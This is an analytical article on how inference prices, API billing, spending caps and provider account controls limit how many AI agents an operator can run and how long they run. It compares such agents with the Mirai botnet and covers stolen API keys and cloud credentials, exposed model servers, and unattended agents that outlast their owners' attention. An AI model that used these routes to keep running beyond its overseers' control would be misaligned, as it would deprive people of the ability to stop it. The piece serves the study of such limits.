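# Inference cost, API billing and stolen cloud credentials as limits on populations of AI agents

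## What an AI agent needs that ordinary malware does not

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. They read files, write programs, run them and fix errors. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. It also cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications had reached a yearly rate of $34 billion by September 2026.

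Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. Most of it is small and carries its own instructions, so once it is on a computer it has nearly everything it needs. An AI agent can also be installed on almost any computer, but it relies on a language model for each decision, and the model needs expensive processors or a paid service. A company running ten thousand coding agents and a criminal running ten thousand agents on other people's machines would both need a source of that computing power. How many agents they can run at once, and for how long, depends on the source.

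### One step of an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The model takes in text and puts out text, and it retains nothing between calls; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine". The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It sends the model requests, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Widely used harnesses include Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw (*SkVM*, 2026).

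*How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes the following cycle. The harness sends a request over the internet with the user's instruction and a description of each tool the model may call, such as one that runs commands on the server. The request also contains an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and identifies the account to charge. In a sample request from Anthropic, the key has its own header, before the model's name.

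The provider's computers then run the model on that text. This step is called inference, as distinct from the training that produced the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers bill by the token. The model first processes the request, then writes its reply one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it.

In this example, the reply is a structured request to run a command that lists the busiest processes on the machine. The harness runs the command and collects the output because, as Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." (Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but most tool use goes through the customer's code.) The harness then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the command's output. The cycle repeats until the model replies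 without calling a tool.

Because the model retains nothing between requests, each request has to include the conversation so far. A twenty-step task can mean twenty requests, each longer than the one before, and each needs an API key that still works. If the provider refuses the ninth request, the harness has the output of the eighth command but no instruction about what to do next.

An API key usually gives access to one provider's models and little else. Cloud credentials, the keys or logins that control an account with a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, give broader access. These companies rent out servers and storage and also sell access to language models, so whoever holds the credentials can often use the models too.

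### A light harness and a heavy model

The harness and the model can run on separate machines, and usually do. The machine that runs the harness is the agent's host, and it can be very cheap. OpenClaw's *Raspberry Pi* guide, which covers installation on a hobbyist's single-board computer, lists hardware costing $35 to $80. The minimum is one gigabyte of memory, one processor core and 500 megabytes of free disk.

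OpenClaw advises users to leave the model in the cloud, because on a Raspberry Pi "even small models are too slow to be useful". Raspberry Pi, the company that makes the boards, presents local models as a way to keep data private and avoid paying a provider, but acknowledges that they may not match the large models in the cloud. The two positions are compatible if the work is simple enough. For an agent that has to plan over many steps, OpenClaw's advice seems safer because the board has limited memory.

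A model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and in a common format each takes two bytes. A model with 70 billion weights therefore occupies 140 gigabytes, and as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) explains, the processor must read all 140 to produce a single token. It then has to read them again for the next one. That gives a simple lower bound:

time per token ≥ size of the weights ÷ speed of the memory

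*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary desktop or server processor moves about 50 gigabytes a second from its main memory. At that speed, the 70-billion-weight model needs 2.8 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply takes about 23 minutes. This assumes the computer has 140 gigabytes of memory.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most inference runs, have much faster memory than ordinary processors. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested four GPUs with rated memory speeds from 300 gigabytes a second (Nvidia's L4) to 3,350 (its H100). A small model of 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so memory speed limits it to at most 21 tokens a second on the L4 and 239 on the H100, compared with fewer than 4 on the ordinary processor. In the tests, the L4 reached about 81% of its rated memory speed and the H100 only 27%, which works out at roughly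 17 and 65 tokens a second for a single conversation. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, likewise name memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main obstacles in inference.

Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. The two models in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), an academic study of malware that relies on a language model, have 20 billion and 120 billion weights and take up about 14 and 65 gigabytes. Some newer models run faster because they read only part of their weights for each token, but the whole file still has to be stored where the processor can read it quickly. If it doesn't fit in memory, the machine has to fetch the rest from storage, which limits how fast the model runs. *LazyWeights* (2026) reports this problem on a small board called the Nano, which could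 not hold even Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

*Ransomware 3.0* also divided the work between machines, but without a commercial provider. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The larger model ran on a machine with GPUs, and the experiments ran on another machine connected to it over a local network.

Agents can share a GPU, because a provider can read the model's weights once and use them to produce a token for many customers at the same time. This is much of the reason hosted models are affordable. But each conversation also needs its own cache of what the model has already processed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in long conversations this cache rivals or exceeds the weights in size, and the hardware has to reread it for every token. Agents tend to have long conversations, so they are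 among the harder customers to serve together on the same GPU.

### The comparison with Mirai

Mirai, a botnet of 2016, is a useful comparison because researchers measured it closely. A botnet is a collection of hijacked machines under one operator's control, and Mirai's operators used theirs to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed it for seven months. Infected devices constantly scanned the internet for others to infect, and some scans reached a block of 4.7 million addresses the researchers were monitoring. They counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

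Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It then held at 200,000 to 300,000, rose briefly to 600,000 at the end of November 2016, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Most of the devices researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Most infected devices scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second. Antonakakis and colleagues call that figure a strict underestimate but still take it as a hint that the devices had weak processors or slow connections.

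Such devices were enough because the program had so little to work out. It tried factory-set passwords from a fixed list and reported each success to a server, from which another program installed Mirai on the new device. Bursztein explains in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the devices relied on central servers to tell them which sites to attack next. But those servers belonged to the operator, and one short order could go to every device at once. Akamai, a company that defends websites against such attacks, recorded 64,000 attack commands over five months, many of them repeats. A population of 64,000 agents would need 64,000 separate replies from a model for each agent to take one step.

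Mirai's costs were correspondingly small. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security journalist's site that the botnet had knocked offline, reported that the attacker had paid a few hundred dollars for the use of 24,000 devices, or a cent or two per device. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley estimated that the same attack cost the devices' owners $13.50 per device, nearly all of it for internet traffic and almost none for electricity. Krebs suspects that this figure is too high. The owners bore that expense, while the operator had a few servers to run and paid almost nothing for each additional infected camera.

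The supply of hosts limited Mirai. Rival versions competed for the same devices, and a reboot wiped the program from memory. The three networks with the largest declines together lost about 69,500 infected devices from September 2016 to February 2017, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign that the network operators had intervened. The supply has since grown. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites a Nokia count of 8 to 9 million devices available for botnet attacks each day in 2026, up from about 1 million before the police action against several botnets that March. Many are probably too weak to run a harness like OpenClaw, but even a small fraction would be a large number of hosts.

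An agent host population, meaning all the machines running a given kind of agent at a given time, also needs model inference. If 250,000 hosts, about the size of Mirai in September 2016, each ran one agent that took one step a minute, and each step needed a 200-token reply, the models would have to generate more than 800,000 tokens a second, in addition to processing their input. At the 65 tokens a second that an H100 managed for one conversation with a small model, this would take nearly 13,000 H100s, whereas Mirai's operators needed none. Sharing each chip among many conversations would greatly reduce that number, and using a more capable model would increase it. A growing population of agents therefore seems likely to run short of inference before it runs short of host machines.

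Some existing malware calls a language model and so depends on the model's provider. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that much of this malware carries its API keys and its instructions to the model in its own code, where defenders can search for them. They searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious software, and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. If the provider cancels a malicious program's key, the program can no longer use the model to make decisions.

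The limit is looser for some agents than for others. An agent that runs once a day uses very little inference, and one with a narrow job might need only a model small enough to run on its host. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines models with millions of weights for use on embedded devices. It notes that earlier research on malware with language models had assumed a cloud service, server-grade hardware or some other outside source of reasoning. Such small models may not be able to do all of an agent's work, and general planning over many steps is especially hard for them.

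### Four ways to obtain inference

An operator can get inference by paying a provider, using a stolen account, running an open-weight model, or having the agent earn the money. Paying is the simplest, but it leaves a payment record and lets the provider close the account. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) gives both as reasons why attackers look elsewhere. With stolen API keys or cloud credentials, someone else is billed until the victim or the provider notices; security researchers call this LLMjacking. An open-weight model needs no provider or key, but somebody has to supply the hardware. An agent that earned its own money could relieve the operator of the bill, but it would still have to spend that money on a provider or hardware.

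Some of the routes Fishbein describes straddle these categories. Several providers give anyone with an email address an account with a limited free allowance. Another route is through exposed model servers, which are privately run machines that answer anyone on the internet without a password. A stranger who finds one can use an open-weight model while the owner pays for the GPU.

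## What it costs to keep an agent running

An operator can pay for inference by the token through a provider's API, or rent processors by the hour and run an open-weight model on them. The API bill depends on how much text the agent processes. The rent on a processor is the same whether the agent is working or idle, so the cost per agent depends on how many agents share the machine.

### The provider's bill

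OpenAI works out a customer's charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by the rate for that category and adding the results. For one agent over one day:

cost per agent-day = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Input is the text the harness sends, and output is the text the model writes. Cached input is text the provider processed for an earlier request and kept in a form the model can reuse. Output costs five times as much as fresh input at both Anthropic and OpenAI, probably because a model can process many input tokens together but writes its output one token at a time.

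Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, also at $8 and $40, with cached input at 40 cents, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The price tracker ModelIndex.ai shows the same prices at OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol at a quarter of Astra's price and GPT-6 Luna at an eightieth.

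Providers also charge for putting text into the cache. OpenAI's rate is 1.25 times the ordinary input price to keep the text for 30 minutes, or 2.5 times the ordinary price for 12 hours. A rate card that Anthropic issued for its previous generation of models has 1.25 times the ordinary price for five minutes and twice the ordinary price for an hour. Suppose that Anthropic kept those multiples for Fable 5.2, and that the harness caches everything it sends for the shorter period. The prices per million tokens are then:

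| Model | Fresh input, including caching | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $10.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Customers pay less if they can wait for results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 50% off work sent in batches, 30% off requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight. Agents can't easily use these discounts because they need the result of one step before they can choose the next. If every step took the full two hours, a hundred-step task would take more than eight days.

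### Why agents reread so much

Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, the input adds up quickly. If the first request has *s* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then after *n* steps:

total input = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The last term grows with the square of the number of steps. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* gives the same rule for the total bill.

In a coding session that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files, each step might add 1,500 tokens from the model's reply and the output of the command it called. After 50 steps the model has processed 2.3 million input tokens, and after 100 steps 8.4 million. The conversation is then only 158,500 tokens long, so the model has processed each token about 53 times on average.

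Input also accounts for most of the cost in other estimates. DoiT, a company that helps customers manage cloud spending, cites an analysis by Vantage of a typical 50-turn coding session. The session uses about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, and input makes up about 85% of the cost. At Fable 5.2's ordinary prices, the input would cost $8.00 and the output $1.60, so input would make up 83% of the total.

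Caching removes most of this expense. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens at each step of the hundred-step session. Without caching, Fable 5.2 would cost $67.40 for input and $2.00 for output. With caching, the operator pays $1.59 in total to process each token the first time it appears, $1.65 for all the rereading and the same $2.00 for output. The total falls from $69.40 to $5.24, and output goes from about 3% of the total to the largest of the three charges. The amount of rereading still grows with the square of the session's length, but each reread token costs a fortieth of the uncached price.

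Caching saves money only if the agent sends its next request before the cache expires. A coding agent usually does, since it takes a step every few seconds or minutes, but an always-on personal agent may not. An agent that keeps a single conversation of 100,000 tokens and wakes every hour to check for work would send 2.4 million input tokens a day. On GPT-6.2 Astra with no usable cache, those tokens cost $19.20 at full price. If the harness pays for the 12-hour cache, it stores the conversation twice a day for $4.00 and rereads it 22 times for $0.88, a total of $4.88. Both figures exclude output, and both apply even if the agent finds nothing to do all day.

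### A household agent and a coding agent

An agent's daily cost depends heavily on its workload, so it helps to price both a light workload and a heavy one.

The household agent handles 20 short tasks a day, such as sorting email or moving an appointment. Each task starts with 8,000 tokens and takes ten steps. Each step adds 500 tokens, 150 of them written by the model. The daily total is 250,000 tokens of fresh input, 1.8 million of cached input and 30,000 of output.

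The coding agent works around the clock, completing 24 of the hundred-step sessions described above. It uses 3.8 million tokens of fresh input, 198 million of cached input and 1.2 million of output.

The scale of the coding agent's usage comes from a real fleet. Tom's Hardware reported that Peter Steinberger, the developer behind OpenClaw, posted a usage record for roughly 100 coding agents that a team of three was running. In 30 days the agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 201 million tokens and 2,500 requests per agent per day. The coding agent here uses 203 million tokens and makes 2,400 requests a day. The division into fresh, cached and output tokens is an assumption.

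The largest population an operator can afford is then:

N = daily budget ÷ cost per agent-day

With a budget of $1,000 a day:

| Model | Household agent, cost per day | Coding agent, cost per day | Household agents on $1,000 a day | Coding agents on $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.06 | $126 | 246 | 7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.42 | $165 | 226 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.11 | $41 | 904 | 24 |
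| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $3.06 | about 15,600 | 326 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, yet the coding agent costs $40 a day more on Astra. The whole difference comes from cached input, which makes up nearly all of the agent's tokens.

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of job. On Fable 5.2, the coding agent costs 31 times as much as the household agent, while running the coding agent on Fable 5.2 costs 41 times as much as running it on Luna. But the table favors small models because it assumes that every model needs the same number of steps, and a weak model may take more steps or fail and start again. OpenAI, for example, estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, although its tokens cost more.

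Some operators have a fixed sum, such as a prepaid balance, instead of a daily income. The sum buys a limited number of agent-days, which the operator can use quickly or slowly. On Fable 5.2, $10,000 would run 80 coding agents for about a day or eight for about ten days.

Running the household agent on Fable 5.2 across about 250,000 hosts, the size of Mirai in September 2016, would cost roughly $1 million a day. The coding agent would cost $31 million a day. On Luna, the household agent would cost only about $16,000 a day, which a well-funded criminal group might be able to afford. Inference is therefore too expensive for almost anyone to run a very large population of capable, busy agents, but not to run a large population of simple ones.

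### Renting the processors

An operator with an open-weight model can rent a server and ignore the price of tokens. The cost becomes:

cost per agent-day = 24 × hourly rent ÷ number of agents the server can run at once

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models as agents, so their hardware is a useful guide to what an agent needs. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion, needed two H100s.

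If the A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, it costs $24 to $48 a day, and a budget of $1,000 a day supports 20 to 41 agents at one agent per A100. If the pair of H100s rents for $5 to $8 an hour, it costs $120 to $192 a day, and the same budget supports five to eight agents at one per pair.

If each server runs only one agent, renting an A100 for a day costs 6 to 12 times as much as running the household agent on Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. For the coding agent, the rent is well below the $126 bill for Fable but at least seven times the bill for Luna.

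One agent leaves most of the server's capacity unused. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes. For each token, the processor has to read all of the weights and the conversation's cache, which might take up another 2 gigabytes. An A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a single conversation gets at most 36 tokens a second. At that speed, the household agent's daily output takes 14 minutes to generate, and the processor is mostly idle for the rest of the day. The coding agent's output takes a little over nine hours.

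Batching means generating tokens for several conversations during the same pass through the weights. Memory limits how many:

conversations at once ≤ (processor memory − size of the weights) ÷ cache per conversation

The A100 has 26 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for 13 conversations at 2 gigabytes each. The processor now reads all 80 gigabytes for each round of tokens, so each conversation slows to at most 25 tokens a second. Together, the 13 conversations produce up to 325 tokens a second, nine times as many as one conversation running alone. The rent per agent falls to between $1.85 and $3.69 a day, and $1,000 a day supports 260 to 533 agents.

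Those figures are optimistic, because real processors fall short of their rated memory speed and the server also needs time to process fresh input. The number of agents also depends heavily on the size of the cache. If each conversation needed 5 gigabytes of cache, only five would fit in memory, and $1,000 a day would support 100 to 205 agents. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would free 27 gigabytes and make room for ten conversations, but it might lower the quality of the model's output.

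The larger Qwen model would need 244 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, but two H100s have only 160 gigabytes between them, so the model must be compressed to fit. At one byte per weight, it leaves 38 gigabytes free, enough for seven conversations of 5 gigabytes each. Each agent then costs $17 to $27 a day, and $1,000 a day supports 35 to 56 agents.

One server can support many more household agents than coding agents. Household agents' conversations average about 10,000 tokens, against 84,000 for the coding agent, so their caches are smaller. They are also idle most of the day. If no more than one in ten is active at any moment, an A100 with room for 13 conversations can serve 130 household agents, at a cost of 18 to 37 cents per agent per day. An operator with only three such agents still pays the full rent for the A100.

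An operator who rents a processor, unlike a commercial provider, has to supply all the work that fills it. Even when well filled, the A100 costs about the same per coding agent as Luna, so renting may save less money than the hourly rate suggests. Renting also means that no model provider can cut the agents off, a benefit that this cost comparison doesn't include.

### What people have spent

Steinberger's fleet provides the clearest measured cost per agent. He posted a record of $1,305,088.81 in spending over 30 days, or about $435 per agent per day. His employer, OpenAI, covered the bill.

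Much of that bill paid for speed. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, Steinberger said the agents were using Fast Mode and that standard service would have cost about $300,000. (The Next Web calls this a 70% reduction, but the two figures imply 77%.) The standard rate would have been about $100 per agent per day, not far from the $126 and $165 calculated above for the newest models. It would also have been just 50 cents per million tokens, which makes sense only if the great majority of the tokens were cached.

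In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, valued at API list prices. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. These figures come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

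Dividing the spending by the running time gives about $421 for eight hours of one agent's work, or $53 an hour. At that rate, running one agent around the clock would cost more than $1,260 a day, so a budget of $1,000 a day would not pay for one.

This figure is rough because it divides a median by an average, and average spending is probably well above the median. An earlier report of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), puts the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000.

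List prices also presumably overstate what the work cost OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but OpenAI had valued the tokens at what an outside customer would pay. List price is the relevant figure for an outsider who wanted to run the same agents.

Most users of AI coding tools spend far less. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that in the ten months to May 2026, the median user's monthly cost rose from about $5 to $81 at a typical company, and from $10 to $170 at a company at the 75th percentile. Eighty-one dollars a month is less than $3 a day, close to what the household agent costs. Spending was this low because most of these users weren't leaving agents to run on their own. Jellyfish also saw the first users whose monthly spending on tokens exceeded a junior developer's pay.

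### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Prices for the same ability are falling. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, which scores higher on every benchmark where Anthropic compares the two. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40, which matters more for agents. The coding agent described above would have cost $306 a day on GPT-6 Astra and costs $165 on GPT-6.2 Astra, a 46% drop, compared with 20% for the headline prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the new models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, which would lower the bill further.

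Spending has nevertheless risen very quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, is based on the company's figures. Spending rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which is consistent with doubling about once a month.

Part of the growth in spending comes from running more agents for longer. At OpenAI, agent running time rose about 80%, from 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher in October, while the median researcher's spending quadrupled. On these figures, the cost of eight hours of one agent's work roughly doubled, from $194 to $421, though this estimate again mixes medians and averages and should be treated with caution.

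One likely reason is that people move to better models as they come out and give them harder work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the median researcher's spending at OpenAI stayed around $150 a day from June into July and then rose steeply to about $600. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Astra's tokens cost five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's and a hundred times as much as Luna's. Someone who moved all their work from Sol to Astra would pay much more even if both prices had just fallen.

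Harder work also tends to require longer sessions. A 200-step version of the coding session costs 28% more than two separate 100-step sessions on Fable 5.2, and 68% more on GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is larger on Astra because OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached input, and raises the price of output by half, for any request of more than 272,000 input tokens. The last 25 steps of the longer session exceed that threshold. A harness can avoid the surcharge by replacing old parts of the conversation with a summary, but the agent may lose details it needs later.

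Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much per token and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. An agent running nonstop in fast mode could therefore do up to 2.5 times as much work in a day, at up to five times the cost.

A lead agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of them, or even more than a thousand. Each subagent has its own conversation with the model, which adds tokens to the bill. If a thousand subagents each used as many tokens as the coding agent, what looked to the user like one agent would cost $126,000 a day.

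Falling prices let an operator run more agents only if each agent's workload stays the same. At a fixed workload, $1,000 a day paid for three coding agents on GPT-6 Astra and pays for six on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the operator doubled each agent's token use, the same budget would again pay for three.

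## How billing and account controls stop an agent

An operator who can afford to run an agent still needs a provider to accept the agent's requests. The round-the-clock coding agent described earlier makes about 2,400 requests a day, one for each step, and the provider can refuse any of them. After a refusal, the agent stops unless its harness has another key or another model to try.

### Where a paid request can fail

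A provider runs the model only if the request includes a working key from an open account with money or credit. The provider also limits how fast each customer can use the model and how much they can spend in a month, and it may check the text for signs of misuse.

| Control point | Who can close it | How the agent can resume |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The account's owner or the provider | A new key |
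| Account | The provider, or the cloud company that sold the access | An appeal or a different account |
| Payment method | The owner, the bank or the provider | New credit or a new card |
| Rate limit | The provider; the owner can set a lower one | A short wait |
| Spending cap | The provider; the owner can set a lower one | The next month or a higher cap |
| Misuse review | The provider | A different request, model or account |

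Most of Anthropic's API customers buy credit in advance and can't call the API once it runs out, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* OpenAI also puts new API accounts on prepaid credit, but requests can continue for a while after the balance reaches zero, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. OpenAI deducts any overrun from the next purchase. If someone disputes a payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit, so a cardholder may be able to stop an agent without logging in to the account.

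Rate limits rarely stop an agent for long. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and capacity refills continuously. An account on Start, the lowest standard tier, can generate 100,000 output tokens a minute on the Fable 5 models, while the coding agent averages about 830. If the same limits apply to Fable 5.2, a Start account can serve 120 coding agents at once. The input limit would allow even more, because text read from the cache doesn't count towards it.

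The monthly spending cap is much tighter. Those 120 agents would cost about $15,000 a day and use up the Start tier's $500 in 48 minutes. At the Fable 5.2 prices worked out earlier, the caps allow:

| Tier | Monthly cap | Coding agents running all month | Household agents running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | None (one runs for 4 days) | 4 |
| Build | $1,000 | None (one runs for 8 days) | 8 |
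| Scale | $200,000 | 52 | about 1,640 |

Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, and according to its help pages, a customer can't move up to a higher cap by making a deposit or purchase. New customers may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. An operator with only Start accounts would need about 400 of them to run 52 coding agents all month. The largest customers negotiate their own limits and have no standard monthly cap, so a key belonging to one of them could support far more agents.

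The cap also blocks requests only until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, when Anthropic automatically starts accepting them again.

Misuse review can end in a refused request or a closed account. OpenAI marks some refusals as relating to cyberattacks. When the OpenClaw harness receives one, it can retry the request once on another OpenAI model, Daybreak Blue, if this wouldn't repeat an action the agent has already taken (OpenClaw's *Model failover*). The account stays open. Google disables the accounts and projects of people it catches misusing its Gemini models, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

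When a cloud company sells a developer's model, the two companies divide control. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's models through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic manages the rate limits (AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*). The usual monthly caps also apply, although Anthropic notes that billing works differently. Anthropic has to measure each customer's use to enforce these limits.

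Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform also sell access to Claude, but the customer's agreement is with the cloud company, which bills them (Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*). The cloud company therefore has the customer's name and payment history, and Anthropic may have neither. If Anthropic banned someone from its own API, that person's agents on Bedrock might keep running until Amazon acted too. A ban by Amazon could disrupt the agents more, because it could also cut off the servers that run their harnesses.

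### When the owner stops watching

Someone might install OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, give it an API key and a few daily chores, and stop reading its messages after a few months. The board uses little electricity, so nobody has much reason to unplug it. Whether the agent keeps working depends mainly on how its owner pays for the model.

Here is when each arrangement would stop the household agent, which costs $4.06 a day on Fable 5.2 at API prices:

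| Arrangement | What stops the agent | How long it runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit | The balance runs out or expires | 12 days on $50 |
| Automatic top-up | The card fails or a limit applies | Possibly years, at about $122 a month |
| Monthly card bill | The card fails and the provider suspends the account | At least until a payment fails |
| Flat subscription | The subscription lapses; usage limits only pause the agent | Possibly years, at a fixed fee |
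| Local model | The machine loses power or breaks | No billing limit |

Prepaid credit without automatic top-up is the safest choice for a forgetful owner, but it can last a long time on a cheap model. OpenAI's default first purchase is $10, which runs the household agent for just over two days on GPT-6.2 Astra and about five months on GPT-6 Luna. A $50 balance would last more than two years on Luna, but OpenAI's credits expire after one year, as do Anthropic's.

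Automatic top-up removes this protection. OpenAI turns it on by default when a customer sets up billing, and offers an optional monthly limit on automatic purchases. Anthropic customers have to turn it on themselves. Once it is on, the agent can run until the card expires or the bank refuses a payment. Anthropic's $500 cap wouldn't stop the household agent, which never reaches it. After three years the owner would have spent about $4,400.

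With monthly billing, the agent uses the model first and the owner pays later. Anthropic offers monthly billing to organisations that arrange it with its sales team, and some older OpenAI accounts still have it. Even if the card on file has stopped working, the agent can run for up to a month before the provider tries to collect, and then for as long as the provider allows the bill to go unpaid.

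Most paid Claude subscriptions have one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets each week. An agent that reaches either limit can continue after it resets. Subscribers can also turn on usage credits, which let the agent continue without waiting, at API prices. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes a monthly spending limit for these credits, but the subscriber can set it to "unlimited" and turn on automatic top-up.

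Some agents are designed to work unattended. Anthropic's Claude Duet checks a subscriber's email and other connected accounts every few hours and can draft replies. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet's Background Checks Draw on Subscribers' Plan Limits* (2026) reports that these checks count towards the subscriber's ordinary allowance. If the subscriber lost interest, the checks would presumably continue for as long as the subscription renewed.

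With a local model, the only running cost is electricity, which may go unnoticed on a household bill. The agent could run until the machine fails or someone switches it off.

Even when billing stops an agent, the harness stays on the host. After a credit failure, OpenClaw disables the key for ten minutes and then lets the agent try it again. If that fails, it waits another ten minutes. OpenClaw treats some spending-limit errors as temporary and retries sooner. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, so an agent without credit can keep trying at almost no cost. It could start working again when the monthly cap resets or when the owner buys credit for another project. Billing can therefore quickly reduce the number of active agents without shrinking the agent host population.

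### What happened when Anthropic changed its rules

In early 2026 many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which cost $20 to $200 a month. Some left their agents running all day and used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond what they paid, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026).

Anthropic closed this route in stages. It first changed a server setting, and several outside harnesses, including OpenClaw and OpenCode, suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In mid-February it added the restriction to its terms. This timeline comes from *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技.

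Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, announced the general ban late on a Friday, and it took effect on Saturday 4 April. Anyone using Claude through an outside harness then had to pay by the token, either through the API or through "extra usage" on top of a subscription. The Next Web reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher.

In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Cherny gives limited capacity as the reason: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Caching was part of the problem. VentureBeat explains that Anthropic designed Claude Code to reuse as much cached text as possible, and outside harnesses often reused less. In the hundred-step coding session worked out earlier, caching reduced the cost from $69.40 to $5.24, so a harness that never used the cache would cost 13 times as much to serve.

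凤凰网科技 cites an unsourced estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. Some must have used other companies' models, but if all had been household agents on $20 subscriptions, their owners would have paid about $90,000 a day in total. At today's API prices for Fable 5.2, the same agents would cost about $548,000 a day.

The ban raised the price of running OpenClaw on Claude but didn't prevent it. Owners could pay more, switch to another provider or turn the agent off, and Axios found some considering models on their own machines. The number who gave up is unknown. An agent whose owner was no longer watching would have stopped that weekend unless it already had an API key or another model to fall back on, or its owner had already agreed to pay for extra usage. A billing change might therefore remove neglected agents more effectively than those whose operators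 are determined to keep them running.

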